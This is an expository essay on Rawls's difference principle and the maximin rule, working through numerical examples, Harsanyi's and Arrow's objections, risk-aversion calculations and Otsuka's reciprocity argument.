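# Rawls's maximin principle of justice and the incentives of the most able

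## What the difference principle requires

The difference principle is a standard for judging how a society distributes income, wealth and positions of authority. The American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) proposed it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised edition 1999). It allows some people to have more than others only if no workable arrangement would do more for the worst-off group. Under this principle, a surgeon may earn many times what a hospital porter earns, provided that paying surgeons less would also leave porters, or whoever was then worst off, with less.

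Whether a surgeon's higher salary benefits a porter is a question of fact. If surgeons would train as long and operate as carefully for half the money, the higher salary does not benefit the porter, and the difference principle rules it out. If many of them would take up another occupation instead, the principle may permit the salary. The same principle can therefore permit a nearly equal society or a very unequal one, depending on how the most able people respond to reward.

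### The theory around the principle

Rawls wanted a systematic alternative to utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best institutions are those that produce the most welfare, in total or on average. His main complaint was that utilitarianism gives no satisfactory account of citizens' basic rights.

Rawls's theory starts from an imagined agreement, which he called the original position, in which representatives of free and equal citizens choose the principles that will govern their society. They choose behind a veil of ignorance. They know general facts of economics, psychology and politics, but not their own class, talents, sex, race, religion or aims in life. In John Locke's seventeenth-century version of such an agreement, people know exactly who they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that Locke could therefore suppose that women and men without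 property would sign away their political rights in exchange for the benefits of government. Behind the veil, nobody knows which side of that bargain they would be on. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract binds no one, but Rawls never meant it to be binding and used the original position to work out what people's existing convictions about fairness commit them to.

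The parties choose principles for the basic structure, meaning a society's main political, legal and economic institutions taken together. Rawls singled these out because they shape what people can expect from life, and even what they learn to want, before they make any choices of their own. A society therefore applies the difference principle to its whole system of taxes, schooling, property and wages, not to one employee's salary or the division of one estate. If the rules of that system are just, the incomes that people end up with under them are just too. *Difference principle* (2015), an entry in a Cambridge lexicon of Rawls's thought, criticizes much of the literature for taking the principle out of this setting and treating it as if it were Rawls's whole theory.

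Rawls compared people's positions by their shares of primary goods, the things any citizen needs whatever their aims: liberties, opportunities, powers of office, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. He did not use happiness as the measure because citizens disagree about what makes a life go well. The social bases of self-respect are public facts, such as everyone's having the same basic rights, rather than people's feelings. In 1971 Rawls had described primary goods as things every rational person wants. He later decided that this left it unclear whether the list rested on psychology or on a moral ideal. He chose the ideal and redefined primary goods as what people need as free and equal citizens.

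Rawls set out two principles of justice, the second in two parts, and ranked the three resulting requirements strictly. Equal liberty comes first and gives every citizen the same freedom of thought, conscience, speech and association, the same vote, and the same protection from assault and arbitrary arrest. Fair equality of opportunity comes next and requires, beyond the absence of legal bars, that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever their class of origin. The difference principle comes last and governs only the inequalities that remain once a society has met the other two requirements.

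The ranking forbids trading basic liberties for economic gains. A government may not take the vote from a group on the ground that the group would block policies that raise growth, even if that growth would enrich the group. Nor may it excuse students from conscription on the ground that the economy needs their skills. The basic liberties include the right to hold personal property, but not the right to own means of production or freedom of contract as defenders of laissez-faire understand it. A society may therefore restrict the last two for the sake of the worst-off.

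In the preface to the revised edition, Rawls conceded that the case for the difference principle is "less evident" than the case for the liberties and opportunities ranked above it, and would probably never be as strong.

### The exact demand, and who counts as worst-off

Rawls first required that inequalities be "reasonably expected to be to everyone's advantage", with an equal division of primary goods as the benchmark. Many different distributions can pass that test. His settled version requires that inequalities be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged". It applies to feasible basic structures that already secure equal liberty and fair opportunity. Under each structure, the least advantaged are the group with the smallest expected share of primary goods over a whole life. The principle requires the structure under which that smallest share is largest.

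The worst-off group has no fixed membership. Derek Parfit devised a case in which colonial India must choose among three constitutions. The Indians and the British would get 100 each under the first, 120 and 110 under the second, and 115 and 140 under the third. The difference principle selects the third because its lowest share, 115, is higher than 110 or 100. The Indians receive that lowest share, though they would have had 120 under the second constitution. Rawls accepted this. The principle compares the lowest position under each arrangement, whoever occupies it, and does not guarantee that particular people could not have done better under another. He also thought the case unrealistic, since two groups that can each do better than the other under some constitution could presumably share power under a further one. Where a society assigns rights or opportunities by fixed traits such as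 race or sex, however, the inequality has to be acceptable from the position of the people it disfavours, and Rawls doubted that any such inequality ever had been.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, Rawls's original book offers two rough markers of the worst-off for practical purposes: they are either people with half the median income or people with the income and wealth of unskilled workers. Rawls later stressed that he meant people who take part fully in social cooperation and whose physical and mental capacities fall within the normal range. The difference principle divides the proceeds of joint work among those who do a share of it.

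Amartya Sen, Eva Kittay and Martha Nussbaum all criticized that restriction, arguing that a measure based on income overlooks people with serious disabilities, who need more resources than others to do the same things. Rawls agreed that it would be unfair to apply the same index to them. He assigned their claims to fair equality of opportunity and to further principles of assistance. He never spelled out those further principles, which leaves a large gap in a theory centered on the worst off.

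The economist Richard Musgrave pointed out in 1974 that an index without leisure gives odd results: a skilled worker who earns in twenty hours what a labourer earns in sixty counts as no better off, and someone who could work but prefers to surf all day counts among the poorest. Rawls replied in his 1988 article *The priority of right and ideas of the good* that people who surf all day off Malibu "must find a way to support themselves" and have no claim on public funds. He suggested adding leisure to the index. If a standard working day is eight hours, someone who does no work has eight extra hours of leisure, which Rawls proposed to count as equal to the whole share of a worst-off person who works full time. The surfer would then count as no worse off than the poorest full-time workers. The proposal assumes that work is available, which Rawls said society would have to ensure.

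### Four distributions compared

Suppose a society consists of three groups of equal size and can choose among four economic systems, all of which protect the basic liberties and fair opportunity. The figures stand for expected income, a simplification Rawls often used.

| System | Worst-off | Middle | Best-off | Average | Gap between top and bottom | Standard that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
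| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | Strict equality |
| B | 14 | 18 | 28 | 20 | 14 | Difference principle |
| C | 12 | 24 | 54 | 30 | 42 | Highest average with a minimum of 12 |
| D | 5 | 30 | 85 | 40 | 80 | Highest average |

B and C both give every group more than A does, so both satisfy Rawls's loose formula about everyone's advantage. Only the settled version decides between them, selecting B because 14 is the highest figure in the worst-off column. C would give the middle group 6 more than B and the best-off group 26 more, but these gains don't count because the worst-off would get 2 less. D has twice the average income of B but leaves the bottom third with half of what they would have under strict equality.

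The hard choice is between B and C. System C keeps everyone above a floor and then maximizes the average, which is roughly how many people describe a decent welfare state. Rawls admitted that such mixed standards are much harder to argue against than plain utilitarianism.

Economists call a standard that selects B a maximin criterion, because it maximises the minimum. The maximin rule, by contrast, is a rule for individual decisions. It directs a person who cannot predict the outcome to pick the option whose worst possible outcome is best. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, insisted that these are "two very different things" and set out to defend the criterion with reasons that do not depend on the rule. They are easy to confuse because both select B in the table. A person who follows the rule without knowing which group she will be in picks B out of caution. A legislator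 who knows exactly who will be in each group can still apply the criterion, picking B because she thinks the worst-off have the strongest claim. Her reasoning does not involve caution, so objections to the maximin rule as a way of making decisions do not affect her position. Rawls had encouraged the confusion by using the rule in his argument from the original position, and he later blamed it on faults in his own exposition.

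### The curve of feasible shares

Rawls explained the link between inequality and incentives with a diagram of a society of two groups. The horizontal axis shows the share of the more advantaged group, and the vertical axis shows the share of the worst-off. The curve starts at equal division, rises to a peak and then falls.

The curve rises because higher pay for some can enlarge what there is to share. The extra pay covers the cost of long training, draws people into positions of responsibility and gives them a reason to work harder or at more productive tasks. Part of the added output reaches the worst-off through wages or tax-funded transfers. The curve turns down when a further rise in the pay of the more advantaged no longer adds enough output to cover what it takes from everyone else. In the table, the step from A to B lies on the rising stretch, while the steps to C and D lie past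 the peak.

Each curve belongs to one way of organising the economy, and only wages and salaries vary along it. A better designed economy has a curve that gives the worst-off more for any given return to the more advantaged. The difference principle therefore requires the best available design as well as the right pay structure within it. It does not require endless growth, so a society that has stopped accumulating capital can satisfy it as long as its inequalities still benefit the worst-off.

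Up to the peak, each gain to the more advantaged comes with a gain to the worst-off, so neither group prospers at the other's expense. Rawls stopped there because past the peak the more advantaged can gain only while the worst-off lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies this idea of reciprocity as the main ground for preferring the principle to a guaranteed minimum. A society short of the peak can still improve, but Rawls did not call its inequalities unjust, since each of them does the worst-off some good.

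A utilitarian would continue to the right of the peak. The slope at the peak is zero, so a small step to the right takes almost nothing from the worst-off for each unit it gives the more advantaged, and the sum of the two shares is still rising. The sum is largest where the slope reaches −1 and each unit gained by one group takes a whole unit from the other. Rawls named this the Bentham point, after the founder of utilitarianism. The product of the two shares is largest at a point between the peak and the Bentham point, a solution known from John Nash's theory of bargaining. If *x* is the share of the more advantaged and *y* the share of the worst-off, the slope there is −*y*/*x*, which is gentler than −1 because *y* is smaller than *x*. What Rawls called the feudal point is farthest to the right, where the more advantaged have taken all they can usefully take.

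Whether the principle looks reasonable depends heavily on the shape of the curve. If the curve falls very slowly after the peak, the principle denies the more advantaged an enormous gain to spare the worst-off a trivial loss. If it rises very slowly before the peak, the principle permits the more advantaged an enormous gain for a trivial benefit to the worst-off. Rawls answered that neither shape is likely in a society that meets his higher-ranked principles. Where everyone has a fair chance at education, many people compete for well-paid work, which holds down the premium they can demand. Doctors, for example, could not form an association that restricts entry to the profession and pushes up fees. And where the curve falls slowly, there should be some tax that moves part of the large gain to the worst-off. Rawls set no limit on the ratio between top and bottom incomes and hoped that just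 institutions would keep it within a range that troubles nobody. His reply depends on whether his prediction about labour markets is correct.

The rising part of the curve also depends on the assumption that people need economic incentives to be productive. Lecture notes from Pomona College record the objection that Rawls did not prove this. Parents care for children and scholars pursue questions without being paid by results. The philosopher G. A. Cohen raised a moral version of the objection, asking whether talented people who accept the difference principle can justly hold out for the extra pay.

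### When the worst-off are unaffected

Sometimes a change helps other groups and leaves the worst-off exactly where they were. If the curve runs flat for a while after reaching its peak, the more advantaged could gain along that stretch without making anyone worse off, which economists call a Pareto improvement. On a strict reading, the difference principle forbids this, because the added inequality does nothing for the worst-off.

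Rawls had a second version for this case, the lexical difference principle, which economists call leximin. As Shenoy and Martin (1983) explain in *Two interpretations of the difference principle in Rawls's theory of justice*, leximin first selects the arrangements that make the worst-off group as well off as possible. Among those, it selects the ones that make the second worst-off group as well off as possible, and so on up to the best-off group. If a system E offered (14, 18, 40), it would tie with B for the bottom two groups, and leximin would select E because its top group gets 12 more units. Rawls expected to need this version rarely, since he assumed that in practice a change in one group's fortunes would affect all the others.

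Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006), in *Who are the least advantaged?*, argue that Rawls intended the difference principle to give strict priority to the total or average benefit of a worst-off group, which he defined broadly enough to include people who are not at the very bottom. Many writers instead equate the principle with leximin. Suppose half of the group would get 12 and half 16 under one policy, while everyone in it would get 13 under another. Leximin applied to individuals favors the second policy, because the worst-off would get 13 rather than 12. Rawls's version favors the first, because the group's average would be 14 rather than 13. The wider the group, the less a loss to its poorest members affects the average.

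### Equality and priority

Shenoy and Martin also restated the principle as a two-step procedure. The first step discards every arrangement that could be replaced by another that makes at least one group better off and none worse off. The second selects, from those left, the arrangement with the smallest gap between the top and bottom groups. In the table, this removes A, because every group does better under B, and then selects B, whose gap of 14 is smaller than those of C and D. They proved that the restated version and the difference principle always agree when there are two groups. With three or more, they agree if a condition that Rawls called chain connection holds, which means that whenever a rise at the top lifts the bottom, it also lifts the groups in between. Without chain connection, the results can differ. Given a choice between (14, 18, 40) and (13, 25, 30), the difference principle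 selects the first for its higher minimum, while the restated version selects the second for its smaller gap.

The principle has an egalitarian side, but it does not demand equality. A strict egalitarian prefers A to B even though every group has less under A. Philippe Van Parijs, in *Difference Principles* (2006), finds Rawls's view attractive partly because it avoids "the absurdity of equality at any price" while still refusing to maximise the total regardless of who gets it. An egalitarian can answer that people care about their rank as well as their income. Rawls could accept part of this, because his index includes the social bases of self-respect, and an inequality that damages those leaves the worst-off with less than their incomes suggest. But he would not accept that an inequality is bad when it harms nobody.

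Prioritarianism is closer to the difference principle. It holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, so the worse-off get extra weight in the sum, though never absolute weight. Prioritarians can choose how much extra, and the best option in the table depends on their choice. A mild version counts a unit of income about 1.4 times as much when it goes to someone with half as much income, which is equivalent to adding up the square roots of incomes, and it selects D. If the unit counts twice as much, which is equivalent to adding up logarithms, C is best. C still wins narrowly at eight times, but at sixteen times B is best, as it is for Rawls.

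The agreement is fragile. If the worst-off group's share in C were 13.9 instead of 12, they would lose a tenth of a unit by moving there from B, and even the prioritarian with the sixteenfold weight would prefer C. The difference principle would still require B, however much the other two groups stood to gain from C.

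## Maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls argued that the parties in the original position should choose their principles cautiously, by the maximin rule. He thought a cautious chooser would prefer his two principles of justice to the principle of average utility, under which a society would maximize its members' average welfare. Economists criticized the argument within two years of the book's publication, and Rawls later narrowed his claims for it.

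Rawls illustrated the rule with three decisions whose results depend on which of three circumstances occurs, which the chooser can't control. The first decision yields −$700, $800 or $1,200, the second −$800, $700 or $1,400, and the third $500, $600 or $800. The maximin rule selects the third because its worst result is a gain of $500, while the others could lose $700 or $800. But if the three circumstances are equally likely, the third decision also has the highest average gain, about $633 against $433 for each of the others, so someone who paid no special attention to worst cases would choose it too.

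The rule looks much worse where the two methods disagree. Suppose one option yields either nothing or 1,000 units, and the other yields either a thousandth of a unit or one unit. The maximin rule selects the second option. Rawls discussed this kind of case and wrote that the rule "is not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty". He defended it only under special conditions, which he took from the economist William Fellner.

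### The argument and its conditions

The argument runs as follows:

1. The maximin rule is reasonable when the chooser has no reliable way to estimate probabilities, cares little for anything above the minimum that the rule secures, and could end up with something she could hardly accept if she chose otherwise.
2. All three conditions hold to a high degree in the original position.
3. In the original position, the rule selects Rawls's two principles over average utility, because the worst place in a society governed by his principles is better than the worst place that average utility might allow.
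4. The parties would therefore choose Rawls's two principles.

The veil of ignorance deprives the parties of probabilities. They do not know what kind of society they live in, and Rawls thought they could not even list the possibilities. People often recommend the principle of insufficient reason for such cases, which is to treat possibilities as equally likely if no evidence favours any of them. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied it to someone who draws a ball from one of two urns with different mixtures of red and black, without knowing which urn it is. Rawls assumed that the parties would disregard probabilities based only on this principle. He argued that they are choosing for their descendants as well as for themselves, and that people are more reluctant to take great risks for others.

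Kenneth Arrow observed in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973) that Rawls takes a side in an old and unresolved dispute by assuming that the parties lack probabilities. Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage held that a rational person can express every uncertainty as a probability, while Frank Knight and others denied it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls later gave the lack of probabilities a minor role and rested the argument on the other two conditions for using maximin. If those conditions are strong enough, the parties should choose his principles even if they have some idea of their chances.

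The claim that the parties care little for gains above the minimum is the weakest of the three. Rawls argued that his principles guarantee a satisfactory minimum, which leaves little reason to try for more, and that nobody would risk equal liberties for money. His argument may be right about liberties, but it is much less convincing about income. Pomona College's *The Argument for Rawls's Principles* (2024), a set of lecture notes, objects that primary goods are by definition things everyone wants. Someone who hopes to start a business may care a great deal about what she could earn above the minimum.

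A further difficulty arises if the choice is between systems B and C from the earlier table, where the worst-off get 14 and 12. To prefer B on this ground, a party must care little about anything above 14 but a lot about the difference between 12 and 14. If 12 is already satisfactory, she has little reason to give up a one-in-three chance of 54 for two more units at the bottom. Rawls later denied that he had in mind some natural level below which a person's welfare collapses. He meant the position of the worst-off in a society that fully meets his principles. That definition does not make the step from 12 to 14 especially important.

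Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* argues that uncertainty is irrelevant here, because Rawls's assumptions about what the parties want already settle the choice. Someone who finds anything below a satisfactory minimum unacceptable and has no interest in anything above it will take that minimum whenever she can get it, whatever her odds of getting more or less. The essay also raises the question of what happens in a society too poor to provide the minimum.

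The condition that the alternatives be intolerable has more force. Rawls observed that the principle of average utility might justify serious restrictions of liberty, even if not slavery or serfdom, when the gains to others were large enough. Utilitarians usually reply that the gains never outweigh the losses in practice. Rawls answered that the parties would rather secure their liberties directly than have them depend on speculative calculations. Pomona College's notes call this his best argument but leave open how likely a utilitarian society would be to ever need slavery.

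One of Rawls's own examples shows why he needed this argument to succeed. A slaveholder tells his slaves that slavery produces the highest average happiness in their circumstances, and that he would have chosen the average principle behind the veil even at the risk of becoming a slave. To answer him, the slaves have to show that people in the original position would reject the average principle. They cannot object that he never ran the risk, because Rawls's own agreement is equally hypothetical.

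### Harsanyi's counterexamples

The economist John Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argued against the maximin rule with an everyday example. A person in New York has two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one in the city and an excellent one in Chicago, but to take the Chicago job she has to fly there, and the plane might crash. The worst outcome is a poor job if she stays and death if she goes, so the maximin rule selects the New York job, however safe the flight and however much better the job in Chicago. Anyone who followed the rule consistently could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or marry.

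Harsanyi traced the problem to a lack of continuity. As the probability of a disaster approaches zero, its influence on the decision should shrink too, but under the maximin rule it stays the same. He recommended maximising expected utility instead, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the results for each option, and choosing the option with the highest total. He accepted that the maximin rule sometimes gives sensible results, but argued that it does so only where expected utility would give nearly the same ones.

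Rawls agreed that the rule would be irrational as a general guide and said that he had never proposed it as one. The Chicago case does not meet his conditions, because the traveller can look up accident rates and cares very much about the better job. The case therefore refutes maximin only as a general rule, but it does require Rawls to show that choosing principles is very different from choosing a job.

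Harsanyi's other examples concern the difference principle itself. In the first, two patients have pneumonia and there is enough antibiotic for one. One is otherwise healthy, while the other is dying of cancer and would gain a few months. The difference principle, as Harsanyi read it, gives the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off. In the second, a society has met everyone's material needs and can spend what is left on one of two people. It can teach higher mathematics to someone with exceptional ability and a passion for the subject, or train a person with a severe intellectual disability, who might learn to tie his shoelaces. Harsanyi thought the difference principle would require the training, and would require even a tiny improvement for the worst-off person if that meant denying higher education to many others. Arrow had raised a similar case, in which medical procedures keep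 some people barely alive, with little satisfaction, at a cost that reduces everyone else to poverty.

Rawls replied in his 1974 article on the maximin criterion that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", so it does not tell a doctor how to treat patients or a university how to treat students. Harsanyi answered in a postscript that his examples had nothing to do with scale. A government also has to decide whether scarce medical staff should go to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, and that decision affects hundreds of thousands of people. He asked at what number of people one moral principle could give way to another.

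The appeal to scale is a weak defence. Rawls had a better one in his definition of the worst-off group, which ranks people by primary goods and leaves out those whose capacities fall outside the normal range. By this definition, neither a rich cancer patient nor Harsanyi's second beneficiary is among the worst-off. But this defends the difference principle by narrowing the cases it covers, and Rawls is left without an answer to who should get the antibiotic.

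Harsanyi and Arrow also disputed the idea, which Rawls took from Kant, that utilitarians treat the worst-off merely as means. Harsanyi denied that a hospital treats one patient merely as a means when it gives a drug to another who needs it more. If serving the greater need did treat someone that way, he argued, sacrificing a great need to a trivial one would do so even more. Arrow asked whether a system that uses the talents of the more able to serve the less able does not also treat some people as means.

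Rawls usually replied that such conflicts would not arise in practice. Arrow thought this reply removed any reason to prefer the difference principle to utilitarianism, or the reverse, because the two recommend the same policies if everyone's fortunes rise and fall together. Where fortunes do not move together, he thought the consequences of maximin unacceptable. His claim that the two principles agree holds only up to the peak of Rawls's curve.

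### An equal chance of every place

Harsanyi had used an imagined choice under ignorance in papers of 1953 and 1955, before Rawls published his version. Arrow found the same idea in a 1945 paper by the economist William Vickrey. Harsanyi began with a man who prefers capitalism because he is a wealthy capitalist and would be a minor official under socialism. This is a personal preference, and the man makes a moral judgement only if he chooses as though he were equally likely to be anyone in whichever society he chose.

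In a society of *n* people with utilities *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, each place then has a probability of 1/*n*, and the chooser's expected utility is (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ)/*n*, which is also the society's average utility. A person who maximises expected utility under these assumptions will therefore choose the society with the highest average. The chooser takes on each person's tastes as well as their circumstances, so Harsanyi had to assume that we can compare different people's welfare. He thought we do this constantly, for instance when we decide which friend most needs our time.

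Rawls objected that the equal chances have no basis, and Harsanyi replied that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Suppose someone is offered a choice between $100 if a candidate wins an election and $100 if he loses. If she bets on a win, she in effect puts his chance of winning at one half or more, even if she says she has no opinion. Harsanyi argued that people who follow the maximin rule behind the veil likewise act as if they were nearly certain to be worst-off, and that nothing could justify such a belief.

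The comparison is not exact, because both bets on the election have the same prize, so the choice between them shows only what the person thinks of the odds. Societies differ in what each place is worth, so someone may think every place equally likely and still prefer B to C because they dread poverty.

Harsanyi also gave the equal chances a moral meaning that needs no theory of probability, which is that everyone's interests have the same weight. To answer this, Rawls has to argue that equal concern for people requires more than adding up their interests. Pointing out that the parties lack evidence is not enough. Harsanyi also used the appeal to descendants against maximin. If an ancestor had voted for maximin, he wrote, everyone except the worst-off person could complain that the ancestor had neglected their interests.

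Rawls and Harsanyi also disagreed about what utilities measure. Economists estimate them from the gambles people accept, a method John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed. Rawls objected that a taste for gambling has no moral significance. Harsanyi gave the example of someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, a ticket worth $1 on average. He argued that the purchase shows how much she wants a large sum and how little she would miss a small one, and that a theory of justice should take both into account.

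### How much risk aversion it takes to choose B

If utilities already include people's caution, a utilitarian behind the veil may be very cautious indeed. Arrow proved that the maximin criterion is the extreme case of the average-utility principle, the one that results as aversion to risk grows without limit. A standard way to write the result gives an income *x* the utility

*u*(*x*) = *x*^(1−*r*)/(1−*r*)

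with log *x* in place of this formula when *r* = 1. The number *r* measures risk aversion. At *r* = 0 a person cares only about average income, and the higher *r* is, the more weight she gives to low incomes.

Suppose she has an equal chance of each of *n* places, with incomes *x*₁ to *x*ₙ. The certain income that she would value exactly as much as this lottery is

*W* = [(*x*₁^(1−*r*) + … + *x*ₙ^(1−*r*))/*n*]^(1/(1−*r*))

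and she prefers the society with the highest *W*. Now let *m* be the lowest income and take any *r* above 1. The average inside the square brackets is at most *m*^(1−*r*), which it would equal if everyone had *m*, and at least *m*^(1−*r*)/*n*, the contribution of one person at the bottom. It follows that *W* lies between *m* and *m* × *n*^(1/(*r*−1)). As *r* grows, the second factor shrinks towards 1 and *W* closes in on *m*. In the limit she ranks societies by their lowest income alone.

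Each of the four systems has three groups of equal size, so *W* depends only on the three incomes and *r*. At *r* = 1, *W* is the cube root of the product of the incomes. This gives 19.2 for B (the cube root of 14 × 18 × 28 = 7,056), 25.0 for C (the cube root of 15,552) and 23.4 for D (the cube root of 12,750). At *r* = 2, *W* is the reciprocal of the average of the incomes' reciprocals, which gives 18.4 for B and 20.9 for C.

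| Risk aversion (*r*) | A | B | C | D | System chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 40.0 | D |
| 1 | 10 | 19.2 | 25.0 | 23.4 | C |
| 2 | 10 | 18.4 | 20.9 | 12.2 | C |
| 3 | 10 | 17.8 | 18.2 | 8.5 | C |
| 4 | 10 | 17.3 | 16.6 | 7.2 | B |
| 10 | 10 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 5.6 | B |
| No limit | 10 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 5.0 | B |

D is best until *r* reaches about 0.86, and C is best from there until about 3.3, where B and C are both worth a guaranteed income of 17.6. B is best at higher values of *r*. Someone can therefore choose B without following the maximin rule or believing that she will probably be poor.

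An *r* of 3.3 still implies a lot of caution. A person with that degree of risk aversion would refuse a coin toss that might cost her 27 per cent of her income, however large the prize for winning. At *r* = 1 she would accept the same toss for a prize of a little over 37 per cent of her income. Most people would probably find an *r* of 3.3 excessive in an ordinary gamble, but here the gamble is over one's prospects for a whole life. Rawls himself suggested that reasonable risk aversion in the original position might be so great that average utility and the difference principle would recommend nearly the same distribution of income, in which case the simplicity of the difference principle could decide between them.

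The threshold of 3.3 depends on these particular figures, however. If the worst-off had 13.9 under C instead of 12, a chooser would need an *r* above 11 to prefer B. The same is true if the incomes stayed as they are in the table but the worst-off were one per cent of the population and the other two groups were equal in size. For any finite *r*, she would choose C if the loss to the worst-off were small enough, or if they were a small enough share of the population.

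Harsanyi was willing to use maximin as an approximation. It requires less information than average utility, because one only has to identify who is worst off, not measure how much each person would gain. If economists found that a maximin tax system should take 50 per cent of each extra dollar the highest earners make, a utilitarian could infer that the right rate was probably a little lower.

### A choice made once, for life

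Defenders of Rawls have focused on how unusual the choice in the original position is. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the parties choose once, cannot renegotiate, and settle the conditions under which they will make all their later choices. A party who gambles on average utility and ends up without religious freedom therefore cannot recover the loss with another bet, as an ordinary gambler might hope to.

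This is a good answer to anyone who recommends expected utility because it does well over many repeated choices, but not to Harsanyi. He based his case on rules of consistency that also apply to single choices, such as the rule that a person who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. He could also say that a lifelong loss has a very low utility, which expected utility already takes into account.

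The encyclopedia also compares the parties to people who buy home or health insurance, which is not a sign of unusual timidity. But people buy insurance at a limited price and with some idea of the risk. Someone following the maximin rule would pay any premium that left her even slightly better off than an uninsured loss would. The comparison supports considerable caution behind the veil, as in the upper range of *r*, but not the maximin rule itself.

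A better defence appeals to what is at stake. In Rawls's example with the tiny and the enormous prizes, suppose the chooser needs a thousandth of a unit to stay alive. Taking the option that guarantees it is then sensible, even though the other might yield 1,000. Rawls thought liberty of conscience was like this. In his view, someone prepared to risk the freedom to practise her religion for a chance of more income does not understand what it is to have a religious conviction. Even a person who loves risk has reason to be careful, since she might be born into a repressive society that never lets her take risks.

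In his own paper, Harsanyi argued that economic growth in poor countries might require some limits on civil liberties, and that philosophers should not rule out every such exchange in advance. A party who cannot tell whether she would lose her liberties has good reason to want them guaranteed.

### Where the maximin argument stops

The case for guaranteeing liberties does not extend to the difference principle. Rawls later separated two comparisons that he had treated as one in 1971. The first compares his two principles with average utility as the only principle of justice. Some people might then lose their basic rights under average utility, and Rawls still thought the maximin argument quite decisive in this comparison. The second assumes that a society already guarantees equal liberties and fair opportunity, and concerns only the remaining inequalities. Here the rival to the difference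 principle is the guaranteed-minimum rule, which maximises the average subject to a minimum. With a minimum of 12, this rule selected system C in the earlier table.

The poorest people under C have two units less than they would under B, but they can vote, practise their religion, compete for any position and live decently. A party might well prefer B, but she could not call her worst prospect under C intolerable. This comparison therefore lacks the condition that gave the maximin argument most of its force, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states that maximin is not a rational strategy here. Rawls conceded that maximin gives the difference principle little support. He dropped it from that part of his argument and acknowledged that the reasons he replaced it with were less decisive.

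## Reciprocity and the rival of a guaranteed minimum

Rawls thought the guaranteed-minimum rule, which he called the principle of restricted utility, was the strongest rival to the difference principle. It secures liberties, opportunity and a minimum before it maximises average welfare, so his objections about slavery, persecution and destitution do not apply to it. It differs from his theory only in how it treats inequalities above the minimum.

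According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citizens might set that minimum by balancing their intuitions about what is decent, by fixing it at a third of the median market income, or by choosing the lowest level that covers the needs of a decent life. Rawls himself accepted a minimum based on need. *Types of Justice* (University of Waterloo, 2018) quotes his remark that a principle "requiring that basic needs be met" may come before even the equal liberties, because people in severe poverty cannot take part in society as citizens. He thought a constitution should guarantee such a minimum, but left the difference principle to legislators. The dispute is therefore whether the worst-off have a claim to anything more than the minimum.

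In the earlier table, the difference principle selected B (14, 18, 28) and the guaranteed-minimum rule selected C (12, 24, 54). Rawls had to explain why the worst-off may insist on their extra 2 units when this leaves the middle group with 6 fewer and the best-off group with 26 fewer. He could not use the maximin rule, since life at the bottom of C is acceptable. He turned to other reasons in his 1974 article and gave his fullest account of them in *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001).

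### Reciprocity

Rawls's main argument starts from equal division. Nobody deserves their natural talents or the family they were born into, so nobody has a prior claim to a larger share. People who have more should therefore gain it on terms that those with less can accept, and never at their expense. Moving from A, where everyone has 10, to B meets this condition because all three groups gain. Moving from B to C does not, because the worst-off lose 2 units while the others gain.

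Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, objects that this result depends on the order of the comparisons. C also gives every group more than A does, so moving straight from A to C would benefit everyone. A later move from C to B would then benefit the worst-off at the expense of the other two groups. Rawls arrived at B first because he imagined society moving along his curve from equal division, and the peak is the first point from which nobody can gain without someone else losing. But the points on the curve stand for tax rates, high on the left and low on the right, and Otsuka sees no reason to consider the high rates first.

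Robert Nozick had made a similar complaint in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined the less talented offering to cooperate with the more talented only if they themselves got as much as possible, and the more talented making the same offer in reverse. He asked why the first offer isn't outrageous if the second is. Rawls's answer was that talented people have already benefited from their talents, so giving separate weight to their further gains would "favor the more fortunate twice over". This is a reasonable answer to someone who demands the most they can get, but it works less well against a person behind the veil who chooses C, since she does not know whether she is talented and so cannot be favouring the talented.

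Otsuka finds a better argument in Rawls's remarks, based on who bears the loss. The middle and top groups are already ahead of the worst-off under B, and moving to C would put them further ahead by taking from the people who have least. The better-off can also complain that B denies them gains, but they would do so from a higher position.

Otsuka uses an example from Thomas Nagel to show why comparing people's complaints can lead to a different choice from the one a person would make behind the veil. A family has a healthy child and a disabled child, whose welfare would be 20 and 10 if they moved to the city, or 25 and 6 if they moved to the suburbs. The suburbs give the higher total, 31 against 30, but the disabled child has the stronger claim, because that child is worse off and would have 4 units less in the suburbs than in the city. Now suppose there is only one child, with an even chance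 of turning out healthy or disabled. The child's expected welfare is 15 in the city and 15.5 in the suburbs, and Otsuka thinks the parents should choose the suburbs, because the same child faces both the possible gain and the possible loss. Someone choosing behind the veil, with an equal chance of being anyone, treats the first case as if it were the second.

This seems to me the most convincing reason to prefer B to C, but it raises a problem for Rawls because it compares the claims of separate people, and the self-interested choice in the original position involves no such comparison.

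The argument also assumes that the same people would be worst-off under either system, which Parfit's case of colonial India had already put in doubt. Otsuka imagines a country that can specialise in information technology or in manufacturing. If it specialises in technology under the difference principle, mechanics earn $50,000 and mathematicians $75,000. If it specialises in manufacturing under the guaranteed-minimum rule, mechanics earn $100,000 and mathematicians $40,000. The mechanics are worst-off under the difference principle but would earn twice as much under the alternative, so the alternative would not be at their expense.

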